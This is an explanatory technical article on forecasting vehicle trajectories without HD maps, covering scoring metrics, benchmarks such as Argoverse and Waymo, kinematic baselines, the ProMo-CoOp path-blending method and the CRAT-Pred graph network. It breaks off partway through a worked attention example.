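# Forecasting a vehicle's possible futures without high-definition maps, and what forecast errors mean for driving safety

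## What motion forecasters predict and how they are scored

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, estimates where the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. The car needs these estimates because every manoeuvre takes time. If it starts to cross a junction now, it will still be there two or three seconds later, and whether the crossing is safe depends on where the other traffic will be by then, which its sensors cannot measure.

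### From sensors to a plan

Many self-driving systems divide the work among separate modules. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A perception module estimates what is around the car and how those things are moving. A prediction module forecasts what other road users will do next. A planning module, or planner, then chooses a path and speed for the own car, meaning the self-driving car that makes the forecast.

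The planner uses forecasts largely to rule out paths. It excludes those that could end in a collision and selects a safe course from the rest (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). If the forecast puts an oncoming car in the middle of the junction in two seconds, the planner drops every candidate path that would put its own car there at that moment. If the forecast is wrong, the planner may drop a safe path or keep a dangerous one. Forecasting and planning repeat continuously as the car drives, so a new forecast soon replaces each old one.

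Abdel Madjid and colleagues contrast Waymo, which tests perception, prediction and planning as separate components, with Tesla, whose single network forecasts from camera video. Modular designs like Waymo's remain popular partly because engineers can inspect the forecast on its own and compare it with what happened. Most forecasting research assumes a modular design.

### HD maps, and what is left without one

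A motion forecaster predicts where a vehicle, called the target vehicle, will go. A vehicle's track is the sequence of its observed past positions. Most forecasters use the tracks of the target and its neighbours, along with a high-definition (HD) map, which stores lane connections, traffic rules and the positions of lane lines to within centimetres.

Public research datasets include examples of high-definition maps. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) represents the centreline of each lane as a chain of short straight pieces. Labels on each lane segment record whether it lies in an intersection, whether a traffic control applies to it, whether it turns left or right, and which segments come before and after it. The list of segments that come after is especially useful for forecasting because it shows where a car in that lane can legally go next. Other layers mark the surface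 on which a car could physically drive and give the height of the ground. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) adds three-dimensional lane boundaries, with paint markings and crosswalks, and stores the lines to the nearest centimetre, though the error of the underlying survey may be larger. The Waymo data described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) also include road edges, stop signs, speed bumps, and the state of each traffic signal along with the lanes it controls.

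A position-only forecaster has the tracks of the target and nearby vehicles as its only inputs. In the most common test, each track is twenty pairs of coordinates, one for every tenth of a second. These coordinates don't show how the road ahead bends, whether there is a left turn, or what colour the traffic light is. Some of this can be inferred, since a car that slows down may be about to turn and a neighbour's track may trace out a lane, but the same tracks can fit several futures. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction*, point out that two cars in the same arrangement may go on to follow, merge, cross or yield, and that lane connections would normally help to tell these cases apart.

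"Map-free" is a broader term for any system that drives without a stored HD map, though it may still see the road with cameras or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The literature uses the term loosely. Xiong and colleagues apply it to forecasters that work mainly from tracks, but their list includes MFIG-Net, which also uses observations of traffic lights. The forecaster in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) uses only the target's positions, without even those of its neighbours. A good result for a map-free car with cameras is therefore weak evidence about what a position-only forecaster can do.

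Researchers' reasons for forecasting without a map are mostly practical. Xiong and colleagues cite the effort of building and maintaining HD maps, and the places where a map is missing, incomplete or out of date. Wilson and colleagues gave every recorded scene its own small map partly because lanes and crosswalks at one intersection can differ between visits. Researchers also worry about relying too heavily on the map. Some forecasters assign each vehicle to a lane and then project it along that lane, and Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, note that such methods are sensitive to a wrong assignment. Drivers also turn from the wrong lane and cross solid lines, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out, and a forecaster that considers only legal paths will miss these maneuvers. The argument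 is that a forecaster should still work where there is no reliable map, not that forecasts improve without one.

### The task, stated formally

Suppose a scene holds $N$ vehicles. The input is the position of each vehicle $i$ at each of the last $T_h$ time steps, a point $\mathbf{p}_i^t$ in the plane. The output for the target vehicle is a set of $K$ future paths, each $T_f$ steps long, and a probability for each path:

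$$\{(\hat{\mathbf{Y}}^k, \pi^k)\}_{k=1}^{K}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi^k = 1.$$

Each path is a mode, one distinct future in the forecast, and a forecast with several modes is multimodal. The horizon is how far ahead in time the paths reach. With six modes, a horizon of 3 seconds and ten steps a second, the forecaster outputs 6 × 30 × 2 = 360 coordinates and 6 probabilities. Forecasters usually work in a coordinate frame centred on the target, so that a left turn in Miami and one in Pittsburgh give the model similar inputs.

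A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if it gives a left turn a probability of 0.3 on a thousand occasions, the vehicle should turn left on about three hundred of them.

### Why one path is not enough

Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 10 m/s. It is at the origin, facing along the x-axis, and the y-axis points to its left. Half of the cars that arrive with exactly this track go straight on and reach (30, 0) m after three seconds. The other half slow down, turn left and reach (15, 12) m in the same time.

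Now allow the forecaster a single endpoint $\mathbf{g}$, and train it to make the average squared error as small as possible. The quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{g} - (30, 0) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{g} - (15, 12) \rVert^2,$$

and the minimum lies at the mean of the two outcomes, (22.5, 6) m. That point is √(7.5² + 6²) ≈ 9.6 m from both real endpoints, and no car in the example ever goes there. It wins all the same. Its average squared error is about 92 m², against 185 m² for a forecaster that always outputs the straight path and is exactly right half the time.

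Scoring forecasts by distance instead of squared distance removes the preference for the middle, but it does not solve the problem. If cars split evenly between the two endpoints, every point on the line between them has the same average error of 9.6 m. If they split 60–40, the best single forecast is the more likely endpoint, which is wrong for the other 40% of cars.

More training data would not help either, because the two groups of cars have identical tracks. Li and colleagues say that in real traffic, too, a driver's intent may not be recoverable from the observed motion alone. Even a perfect map leaves some of this uncertainty. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a lane marked for both straight-on and left-turning traffic, where the map shows that both movements are allowed but not which one the driver will make.

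Cui and colleagues, then at Uber, encountered the problem in recorded traffic. Their neural network used an HD map, supplied as an overhead image of the scene. As a car neared an intersection, a version limited to one path forecast roughly the mean of going straight and turning right. A version with two paths forecast one for each option and rated the right turn slightly more probable. The car went straight, and within three time steps the forecast probability of the turn had dropped sharply. A planner using the two-path forecast would have received both possibilities from the start.

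### Three scores

Researchers usually score forecasts open-loop, comparing them with recorded motion without any system acting on them. Three scores are the most common. Below, $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the true position at step $t$, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t^k$ is the forecast position at that step in mode $k$.

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T_f}\sum_{t=1}^{T_f} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_t^k - \mathbf{y}_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_{T_f}^k - \mathbf{y}_{T_f} \rVert$$

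Minimum average displacement error is the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest forecast path. Minimum final displacement error is the distance at the last step only. Miss rate is the share of cases in which every forecast endpoint is more than 2 m from the true one. Lower is better for all three, and the number of forecast paths per case, $K$, is usually 6.

The junction example shows how these scores behave. To keep the arithmetic short, we measure the error only at one, two and three seconds. At those times, the car going straight is at (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), and the turning car is at (9, 1), (14, 5) and (15, 12). The table averages each score over the two equally likely outcomes.

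| Forecast | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, midway between the two outcomes | 4.7 m | 9.6 m | 100% |
| One path, straight on | 4.7 m | 9.6 m | 50% |
| Two paths, one per outcome, off by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m at the three seconds | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 0% |
| The same two paths, plus four that run into buildings | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 0% |

Adding the second path cuts minFDE from 9.6 m to 1.5 m, which shows the benefit of multimodal forecasts. But distance scores alone can mislead. In the first two rows, both distance scores are the same for a forecaster that is never right and one that is right half the time, and only the miss rate differs.

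Published minADE figures also need care because papers compute them in two ways. Chang and colleagues, followed by Xiong and colleagues, pick the mode with the best endpoint and report its average error. Ettinger and colleagues instead report the lowest average error of any mode, as do Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. Suppose one mode is off by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m at three time steps and another by 2.0, 2.0 and 1.2 m. The direct method gives 1.0 m, while the endpoint-first method selects the second mode and gives 1.7 m. The endpoint-first figure is never lower than the direct one, so a small gap between papers that use different methods may come entirely from that difference.

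### What the scores leave out

None of the three formulas uses the probabilities. If a forecaster gave the straight path a probability of 0.99 and the turn 0.01, when the true probability of each is one half, every figure in the table would stay the same. A planner that relied on those probabilities would treat the turn as very unlikely.

One of the two fixes in use is brier-minFDE, which Argoverse 2 uses to rank entries. It adds $(1-\pi)^2$ to minFDE, where $\pi$ is the probability on the mode with the best endpoint. In the junction example, the two-path forecast scores 1.75 with accurate probabilities and 1.99 with the lopsided ones. The added term is small but can change the rankings. In the December 2022 standings that Wilson and colleagues print, GANet had the lowest minFDE, at 1.34 m, but BANet, at 1.36 m, ranked above it because BANet had a lower brier-minFDE.

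Waymo uses mean average precision (mAP), a score from object detection. It treats a confident but wrong path as a false alarm and averages over eight types of motion, so rare U-turns count as much as driving straight. *MotionLM* (2023), which presents a forecaster for the Waymo data, lists a variant called soft mAP as the main score for single-vehicle forecasts and miss rate as the second.

Wrong modes don't raise the error either, as the last row of the table shows. Chang and colleagues noted when they introduced their benchmark that a model with five good paths gets the same error as one with a single good path and four bad ones. On the road, though, a wrong path across the self-driving car's lane can make it brake unnecessarily. Making more guesses can even lower the error. When Chang and colleagues let a simple method, which copies the most similar recorded tracks, make six guesses instead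 of one, its minADE fell from 3.45 to 1.71 m. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more paths, while mAP levelled off at three to six. Chang and colleagues also proposed scoring the share of forecast paths that stay on the driveable surface, which requires a map even when the forecaster has none.

The scores also don't depend on whether the target matters to the own car. If the own car approaches from the opposite direction in the junction example, the target's left turn would cross its path, but driving straight on would not. A forecaster that outputs only the straight path gets the same score as one that outputs only the turn, but it leaves out the future that could cause a crash. Similarly, a 5 m error counts the same for a car driving away as for a car about to pull out.

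Finally, benchmarks score one forecast per target and scene. Bouzidi and colleagues observe that a car on the road forecasts continuously, so a forecaster that keeps switching between "turn" and "straight" can score well on a benchmark and still cause problems for the car's planner. They also found that lower error on recorded data does not always lead to better driving.

### The benchmarks

The benchmark behind most position-only results is the forecasting half of Argoverse, now usually called Argoverse 1. Chang and colleagues collected the data with a fleet of test vehicles in Miami and Pittsburgh. Cars are usually parked or moving at a steady speed, so the team searched 1,006 hours of driving for vehicles at intersections, in turns, changing lanes or in dense traffic, and kept 320 hours. The dataset has 323,557 five-second sequences: 205,942 for training, 39,472 for validation and 78,143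 for testing. (The paper gives a total of 324,557, but the three parts add up to 323,557, which Xiong and colleagues also give.) The three parts come from separate areas of the two cities, so a model cannot score well just by memorising the streets it trained on.

Each sequence gives positions seen from above, ten times a second. The forecaster observes 2 seconds and forecasts the next 3 for one target, always a vehicle. The tracks were produced automatically, and Chang and colleagues warn that they contain some errors because the set is too large to check in full. A rule that extends the target's average velocity in a straight line has a final error of 7.89 m and misses 83% of the time. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison on the validation set, recent forecasters with six guesses mostly have final errors between 1 and 1.5 m.

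Two larger datasets have longer forecast horizons. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenes from six American cities, each with 5 seconds of observed motion and 6 seconds to forecast. The scored road users include buses, cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians as well as cars. The constant-velocity rule has a final position error of 17.44 m on Argoverse 2, more than twice its error on Argoverse 1, because the horizon is twice as long and the dataset favours vehicles that speed up, slow down or turn.

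The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds, also from six cities, and gives the forecaster only 1 second of history to predict 8 seconds of future. Instead of the flat 2 m threshold, its miss rate uses a tolerance that grows with speed and with time into the future and differs for errors along the path and across it, so Waymo and Argoverse miss rates are not comparable. Its tracks are also cleaner than those a car has on the road, because Ettinger and colleagues produced them afterwards with a more powerful system that could use sensor data from before and after each moment. The scores therefore do not reflect the perception errors a forecaster would face in traffic.

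## Forecasting from the target vehicle's own track

The simplest position-only forecasters ignore neighbouring vehicles. They use only the target's own track, typically two seconds of positions, and an assumption about how cars move, based on either physics or recorded paths.

### Constant velocity

The constant-velocity forecaster assumes that the target keeps its present speed and heading. If $\mathbf{p}_0$ is the last observed position and $\mathbf{v}$ the velocity, the forecast $t$ seconds ahead is

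$$\hat{\mathbf{p}}(t) = \mathbf{p}_0 + \mathbf{v}\,t.$$

The velocity has to be estimated from the track, and small position errors can make the forecast much worse. If each coordinate is off by about 10 cm and positions arrive every 0.1 s, dividing the last step by 0.1 s gives a velocity error of about 1.4 m/s, which grows to 4.2 m after three seconds. Fitting a straight line through all twenty positions cuts the velocity error to about 0.04 m/s. However, the line gives the car's speed of about a second ago, so a car braking at 2 m/s² seems to be going almost 2 m/s faster than it is. *MultiPath* (2019) presents a forecaster that uses a map, but its linear baseline is a line fit of this kind. Higher-order curves gave worse results.

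A constant-velocity forecast is often good enough, because most cars are parked or moving steadily. In *Kernel Trajectory Maps for Multi-Modal Probabilistic Motion Prediction* (2019), it beat all but one of the learned methods on the Lankershim traffic data, where cars barely changed speed over the short distances involved.

Forecasting from the target vehicle's own track fails when the driver does something new. *Probabilistic Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction with Lane Attention for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports results on Argoverse 1 for a constant-velocity forecaster that uses a Kalman filter to smooth the noisy positions. The forecaster's final error after three seconds was 5.09 m on the whole validation set and 7.60 m on the cases where the car did not go straight.

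### Constant turning and constant acceleration

Constant velocity is the simplest kinematic forecaster. The others add turning or acceleration, but all of them assume, as *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) explains, that the driver will not change the controls. With speed $v$, heading $\theta$, acceleration $a$ and turn rate $\omega$ at the last observed moment, the forecast is

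$$\hat{x}(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t (v + a s)\cos(\theta + \omega s)\,ds, \qquad \hat{y}(t) = y_0 + \int_0^t (v + a s)\sin(\theta + \omega s)\,ds.$$

Setting $a = \omega = 0$ gives constant velocity again. With $a = 0$ and a steady turn, the path is an arc of a circle of radius $v/\omega$:

$$\hat{x}(t) = x_0 + \frac{v}{\omega}\big[\sin(\theta + \omega t) - \sin\theta\big], \qquad \hat{y}(t) = y_0 + \frac{v}{\omega}\big[\cos\theta - \cos(\theta + \omega t)\big].$$

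Constant acceleration corresponds roughly to a fixed throttle, and a constant turn rate to a fixed wheel angle, according to the *motion model* documentation for Autoware.Auto, an open-source self-driving system.

A constant-turn forecast fails when the driver straightens the wheel. Suppose a car is turning through a junction at 5 m/s and 0.5 radians (29°) per second, one second before the turn ends. Three seconds later, the constant-turn forecast is 4.9 m from the car and its heading is 57° too far round. A constant-velocity forecast is worse, at 6.2 m, but neither is much use to a planner. *An Approach to Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Automatically Generated Traffic Maps* (2018) reports the same failure at real intersections, where most manoeuvres end after a few metres. A method that followed a graph of the junction did better because it forecast that the car would stop turning.

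Acceleration is also hard to measure. With the same 10 cm errors, estimating it from the last three positions gives an error of about 24 m/s², more than twice what hard braking produces. Adding acceleration to a forecaster can therefore make its forecasts worse. In *Efficient Baselines for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2023), it raised a constant-turn forecaster's error by over 40% on unfiltered Argoverse tracks.

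Even choosing the best kinematic model for each car leaves a large error. *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (2020) includes an "oracle" that runs four kinematic models and keeps the forecast closest to the car's actual path. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, its final error over six seconds was 9.06 m, compared with 11.21 m for constant velocity.

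### Six kinematic guesses

Kinematic forecasters can also be multimodal. Bouzidi and colleagues built one that predicts six paths from the target's current motion. One path continues that motion unchanged, two shift the turn rate slightly left or right, and three change the acceleration (speeding up, moderate braking, strong braking).

On nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving, the error at the end of a six-second forecast fell from 7.85 m with a single constant-velocity path to 4.32 m with the best of six paths. Forecasters that use the road layout did much better, with errors as low as 1.23 m, but they took about 20 to 60 milliseconds per forecast, compared with one millisecond for the kinematic version. How useful the kinematic forecasts are depends on the planner, as a later section shows.

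The six paths still don't include slowing down to turn left, a common manoeuvre at a junction, because each path changes only one control. In the previous section's junction example, the turning car starts at 10 m/s and reaches (15, 12) m after three seconds. If the small turn is 0.2 radians per second and the two levels of braking are 2 and 4 m/s², the closest of the six paths is the strong-braking one, which stops in the lane and ends 12.3 m from the turning car.

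### ProMo-CoOp: blending recorded paths

A forecaster can predict a car's path from what similar cars did next, instead of assuming a physical model of motion. On Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues tested a method that copies the most similar recorded track. Its final error was 11.71 m, against 17.44 m for a constant-velocity forecast. Li and colleagues' forecaster, ProMo-CoOp, blends many recorded paths instead of copying one.

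Li and colleagues first shift each training path to start at the origin and rotate it to run as nearly as possible along the x-axis. They do the same to the target's observed track, and reverse the shift and rotation at the end. They rotate a training path according to its whole length but can rotate the target only according to its observed part. A training path that ends in a left turn therefore starts out tilted to the right, unlike the target's track. It is unclear how much this mismatch reduces accuracy.

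Li and colleagues next sort the training paths into groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each path to the nearest group average and recomputes the averages. Each path has 10 observed and 20 future positions, so the groups reflect both past and future motion. They tried 6, 10, 12 and 15 groups and kept 12, which gave the clearest separation between groups.

Fixing the groups in advance helps keep the modes distinct. *MultiPath*, which also starts from clustered paths, tests this on an invented three-way junction where cars take the three exits with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The network that started from three clustered paths recovered all three exits, whereas a network that had to learn five paths without them produced only one or two distinct ones.

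Many paths fall between groups, so Li and colleagues replace the hard sorting with probabilities. They describe each group $k$ by a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}_k$, with the mean and covariance of its paths and a weight $\pi_k$ equal to its share of the data. Together the twelve form a Gaussian mixture. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that training path $i$ belongs to group $k$:

$$p(k \mid i) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}_k(i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}_j(i)}.$$

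A path between "straight on" and "bearing left" might score 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other.

To make a forecast, ProMo-CoOp solves one optimisation problem per group. The unknowns are a weight $w_i$ for every training path and a mismatch $\epsilon_t$ for every observed step:

$$\min_{w,\,\epsilon}\; \sum_{t=1}^{10} \epsilon_t \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i}{p(k \mid i) + \delta}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \Big\lVert \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{s}^{(i)}_t - \mathbf{s}_t \Big\rVert \le \epsilon_t, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

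Here $\mathbf{s}_t$ is the target's position at observed step $t$, and $\mathbf{s}^{(i)}_t$ is the position of training path $i$ at that step. The forecast for each later step $t$ is the same weighted sum of the training paths' positions, $\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{s}^{(i)}_t$.

The mismatch term, $\sum \epsilon_t$, keeps the blend close to the observed track. Li and colleagues approximate the straight-line distance between the two at each step, which keeps the problem easy to solve. With the constants in their paper, the approximation equals the larger of the x-axis and y-axis gaps.

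The membership term, $\sum w_i/(p(k \mid i)+\delta)$, penalizes weight on paths that are unlikely to belong to group $k$. A weight of 0.2 adds about 0.2 to the term if the path certainly belongs to the group, but about 2 if the path's membership is 0.1. Using the second path instead of the first is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the blend more than 1.8 m closer to the observed track, summed over the ten steps. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero.

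Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, every forecast lies within the range that the training paths span, known as their convex hull. Li and colleagues say this favours feasible forecasts. It rules out wild ones but still allows the midpoint of a straight path and a left turn, where no car went in the previous section's example. Only the membership term discourages that blend.

The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best possible answer. Twelve solutions give twelve paths but no probabilities for them.

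### The test in CARLA

Li and colleagues tested ProMo-CoOp on recordings from Town01, a town in the CARLA driving simulator. *PRECOG* (2019) introduced these recordings along with a forecaster. The dataset has 60,701 training scenes and 7,567 test scenes, each with one target vehicle driven by the simulator's autopilot. Li and colleagues describe the task as observing 2 seconds and forecasting the next 4.

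The score is minMSD, the mean squared distance in square metres between the true path and the closest forecast path. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Li and colleagues compared their method with DESIRE and Social GAN, two older neural forecasters, and with flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into plausible paths.

| Forecaster | Paths | minMSD (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant velocity) | 1 | 2.47 |
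| DESIRE | 12 | 1.07 |
| Social GAN | 12 | 0.92 |
| Flow matching | 12 | 0.79 |
| *PRECOG* | 12 | 0.50 |
| ProMo-CoOp | 12 | 0.36 |
| ProMo-CoOp without the membership term | 12 | 1.29 |
| ProMo-CoOp with inferred logic constraints | 12 | 0.48 |
| ProMo-CoOp with true logic constraints | 12 | 0.20 |

The 0.50 matches the score that *PRECOG* reports for a version of its forecaster without lidar. With lidar, the same forecaster scored 0.136, far better than ProMo-CoOp. The comparison is reasonable between forecasters that use only positions, but it does not show that blending paths works better than using sensors.

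The forecast horizon is also uncertain, because *PRECOG* describes the twenty steps as 2 seconds in its main text and as 4 seconds in an appendix. If both teams used the same files, their scores remain comparable, but the forecasts may reach only half as far as Li and colleagues state. That would matter a great deal when comparing the scores with results from elsewhere, since extending the horizon from 2 to 4 seconds raised minMSD from 0.447 to 2.500 in a five-vehicle test in Town01.

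The logic constraints are an optional extension. For each group, a neural network learns a rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "at some point between steps 15 and 25, the car is at least 3 m to the left". A flow-matching model then estimates which conditions the target will meet, and the optimiser favours paths that agree. When Li and colleagues supplied the correct conditions, which depend on the target's future path, minMSD fell to 0.20. With estimated conditions it rose to 0.48, worse than using no rules. Li and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate estimates. The estimator uses the same two seconds of track as the rest of the method, so it adds no new evidence.

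### Twelve guesses against one

The table unfairly compares the best of twelve paths with a single straight line. Extra guesses alone lower the error, as they did for the method that copies recorded tracks, and the six kinematic guesses above cut it almost in half without better physics. *MultiPath* puts the linear baseline's score in brackets for measures designed for several paths.

The version without the membership term roughly corrects for the advantage of having twelve guesses. The group $k$ appears only in that term, so without it all twelve problems are identical and should yield the same path. The resulting minMSD of 1.29 is therefore close to a single-path score, though a poor one, because many blends fit the observed track equally well, with nothing to distinguish them. If so, blending recorded paths roughly halves the linear baseline's minMSD, and having twelve distinct guesses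 accounts for the drop from 1.29 to 0.36. A cleaner test would also give the simple methods twelve guesses, such as twelve kinematic paths or the twelve most similar recorded tracks, but Li and colleagues report neither.

The other baselines also had twelve paths, so ProMo-CoOp's lead over them does not come from the number of guesses.

### Could one town stand in for a map?

ProMo-CoOp receives no map, but its training and test paths come from the same simulated streets. The training paths may therefore carry some of the information that a map would supply, though Li and colleagues did not test this. Shifting and rotating the paths removes each car's location, so the method cannot look up which junction the target is approaching. But if Town01 has only a few kinds of bend and the autopilot always slows for them in the same way, the method could identify the bend from two seconds of braking.

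Some evidence supports this. When Li and colleagues added the true future to the matching constraints, the error was 0.00, so blends of training paths could reproduce the test paths almost exactly. In *Kernel Trajectory Maps for Multi-Modal Probabilistic Motion Prediction*, a forecaster trained on paths from one place predicted a sharp bend in the road that was barely visible in the observed track.

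Some results in *PRECOG* point the other way. The paper trained forecasters in one simulated town, Town01, and also tested them in another, Town02, which they had never encountered. The two that used only positions had lower error in Town02. With five vehicles, minMSD was 0.784 in Town02 and 1.102 in Town01 for the version without lidar, and 0.979 and 1.141 for Social GAN. Town02 may simply be easier, and it has the same simulator and autopilot, so these results are weak evidence about real streets. They do suggest that knowing one particular town matters less than the inference implies. Running ProMo-CoOp on the Town02 recordings in the same dataset would test this directly.

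Li and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour unlike anything in the training paths may be poorly covered, and they leave real-world data to future work.

### When the track breaks

Every method in this section assumes a clean track of the right car. On the road, a tracker builds that track by linking detections from one moment to the next, and it can lose a car behind a lorry or confuse two cars. Lost track history contributed to the fatal 2018 Uber crash, which a later section covers.

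A newly detected car has almost no track. One position gives no velocity, and two give the noisy estimate described above. Mixing up two cars' identities can do more harm because the track still looks complete. If the tracker switches between two parallel cars 3.5 m apart halfway through a two-second track, a line fitted through the positions shows the car drifting sideways at 2.6 m/s and puts it 8.6 m to one side of its true position three seconds later. The planner would then receive a confident but false forecast of a lane change.

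In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested QCNet, a strong forecaster that uses an HD map, without tracks by removing the identities that link each car's detections over time. On Argoverse 2, its minFDE with six paths rose from 1.29 to 3.23 m and its miss rate from 16% to 52%.

Much of that increase in error arose because QCNet had not been trained with missing tracks. After the team retrained part of it with randomly hidden tracks, minFDE fell back to 1.49 m and the miss rate to 21%. Their own system, HiMAP, reached 1.33 m and 17% without track identities. It marks which lanes were occupied at each past moment, then works backwards from the target's current state to reconstruct where the car probably came from.

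Xu and colleagues also restored QCNet's tracks one step at a time. QCNet needed 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds, to reach a lower final error than HiMAP. In that time the average vehicle travelled 10.7 m, and fast ones more than 30 m.

Unlike a position-only forecaster, these forecasters received the car's current velocity and heading with each detection, and had an HD map showing where the lanes led. A position-only forecaster that loses the car's past track is left with a single point, so its accuracy would probably drop more than QCNet's did. It also can't use HiMAP's remedy, because reconstructing the past from occupied lanes requires the lanes' locations.

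Smaller errors in the track are easier to handle. In *PRECOG*, a forecaster trained on tracks with random position errors was more accurate than one trained on clean tracks, on both noisy and clean test data.

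## Adding nearby vehicles: CRAT-Pred

A target vehicle's own track doesn't show a manoeuvre that another vehicle is about to force the driver to make. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 40 m behind a lorry doing 20 m/s in the same lane. The car's track is steady, so a constant-velocity forecast has it hitting the lorry after four seconds. The driver will brake or change lane well before that, but predicting this requires the lorry's track.

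Merging is similar. When a car on a slip road draws level with a car in the lane it has to join, its own track may look the same whether it will merge ahead or behind. The other car's speed and the gaps around it make one more likely. But neighbouring vehicles rarely determine what a car will do. The car behind the lorry can still brake or overtake, so a forecaster that uses neighbours still needs several modes.

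### Social pooling on motorways

*Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) introduced an early design for motorway traffic. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) encodes each vehicle's track, reading it step by step and keeping a running summary as a list of numbers. The method then lays a grid over the road around the target vehicle, with three columns for the target's lane and the lanes on either side, and thirteen rows, each 15 feet long, or about one car length. Each neighbour's summary goes into the cell for its position.

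Small filters slide over this grid, so a pattern learned in one cell carries over to the cells near it. Older versions of social pooling learned about every cell separately. Deo and Trivedi trained both designs on data with no cars in the odd-numbered cells of the target's lane, then tested them on data with no cars in the even-numbered cells. The older design lost almost all its advantage over a forecaster that ignored neighbours, while the sliding filters lost much less.

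The network forecasts one path and one probability for each of six manoeuvres: staying in lane, changing to the left lane or changing to the right lane, each with or without braking. A manoeuvre counts as braking if the average speed over the next five seconds is below 80% of the present speed. Each recorded case contains only the manoeuvre the driver made, so training corrects only that manoeuvre's path and probability.

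On recordings from two American freeways, the root-mean-square error after five seconds was 6.68 m for constant velocity, 6.27 m for an LSTM given only the target's track, and 4.37 m for a network that also had the neighbours' tracks. The neighbours account for 1.90 m of the 2.31 m gain over constant velocity. The version with six manoeuvres had a slightly higher error, 4.52 m, but assigned a higher likelihood to the paths drivers actually took. Squared error favours predicting the average of the possible paths, and Deo and Trivedi note that the average of overtaking on the left and on the right is to speed up in the same lane, straight towards the car in front.

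The design requires each vehicle's lane to be known, and its list of manoeuvres suits a freeway. Its grid covers three parallel lanes, which a junction doesn't have.

### How CRAT-Pred encodes a scene

*CRAT-Pred* (Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid with a graph that can hold any number of vehicles in any arrangement. Its network learns its own modes instead of using a list of manoeuvres. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University, designed it to forecast from tracks alone.

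**Displacements.** The input for each vehicle at each time step is three numbers: how far it moved in x and in y since the previous step, and a flag that is 1 if the sensors detected it and 0 if they missed it. A car moving along the x-axis at 10 m/s gives (1, 0, 1) every tenth of a second. A parked car gives (0, 0, 1), and a car that the sensors missed gives (0, 0, 0). The x-axis points along the target's last displacement, so its direction is sensitive to position errors when the target is slow. At 1 m/s the last displacement is 10 cm, and a sideways position error of 10 cm rotates the whole scene by 45°.

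**Recurrent encoder.** An LSTM turns each vehicle's displacements into 128 numbers, its features. All vehicles share the same network weights.

**Graph convolution.** Displacements leave out where the vehicles are relative to each other. A car 10 m ahead of the target and a car 100 m ahead give identical inputs if they move alike. The next stage puts this information back. Every vehicle is a node, and the link between vehicles $i$ and $j$ carries the offset between their present positions, $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$. Each node then updates its features $\mathbf{v}_i$:

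$$\mathbf{v}_i' = \mathbf{v}_i + \sum_{j} \sigma(\mathbf{z}_{ij}\mathbf{W}_f + \mathbf{b}_f) \odot g(\mathbf{z}_{ij}\mathbf{W}_s + \mathbf{b}_s).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{ij}$ joins the features of both vehicles and their offset into one list, and the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are learned. The function $g$ produces a message from vehicle $j$, and $\sigma$ produces a gate between 0 and 1 for each feature of that message. The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying the two entry by entry. Because the formula adds up the messages, it works for any number of vehicles. The operation comes from materials science, where it is used to predict the properties of crystals, and CRAT-Pred applies it twice.

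For each vehicle, a further layer called self-attention combines information from all the vehicles, giving some more weight than others. It computes three shorter lists of numbers from each vehicle's features, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one vehicle's query with every vehicle's key to get a set of weights, then outputs the weighted average of the values. CRAT-Pred runs four such comparisons, called heads, in parallel, with lists of 32 numbers.

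For each mode, a small separate decoder network turns the target's final features into 30 future positions, expressed as offsets from where the target is now.

### One attention step with three vehicles

Suppose A is the target, B is a car slowing down ahead of it, and C is a car parked on the far side of the road. Each list here has two numbers instead of 32, and all the numbers are invented. A's query is (2, 1).

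| Vehicle | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
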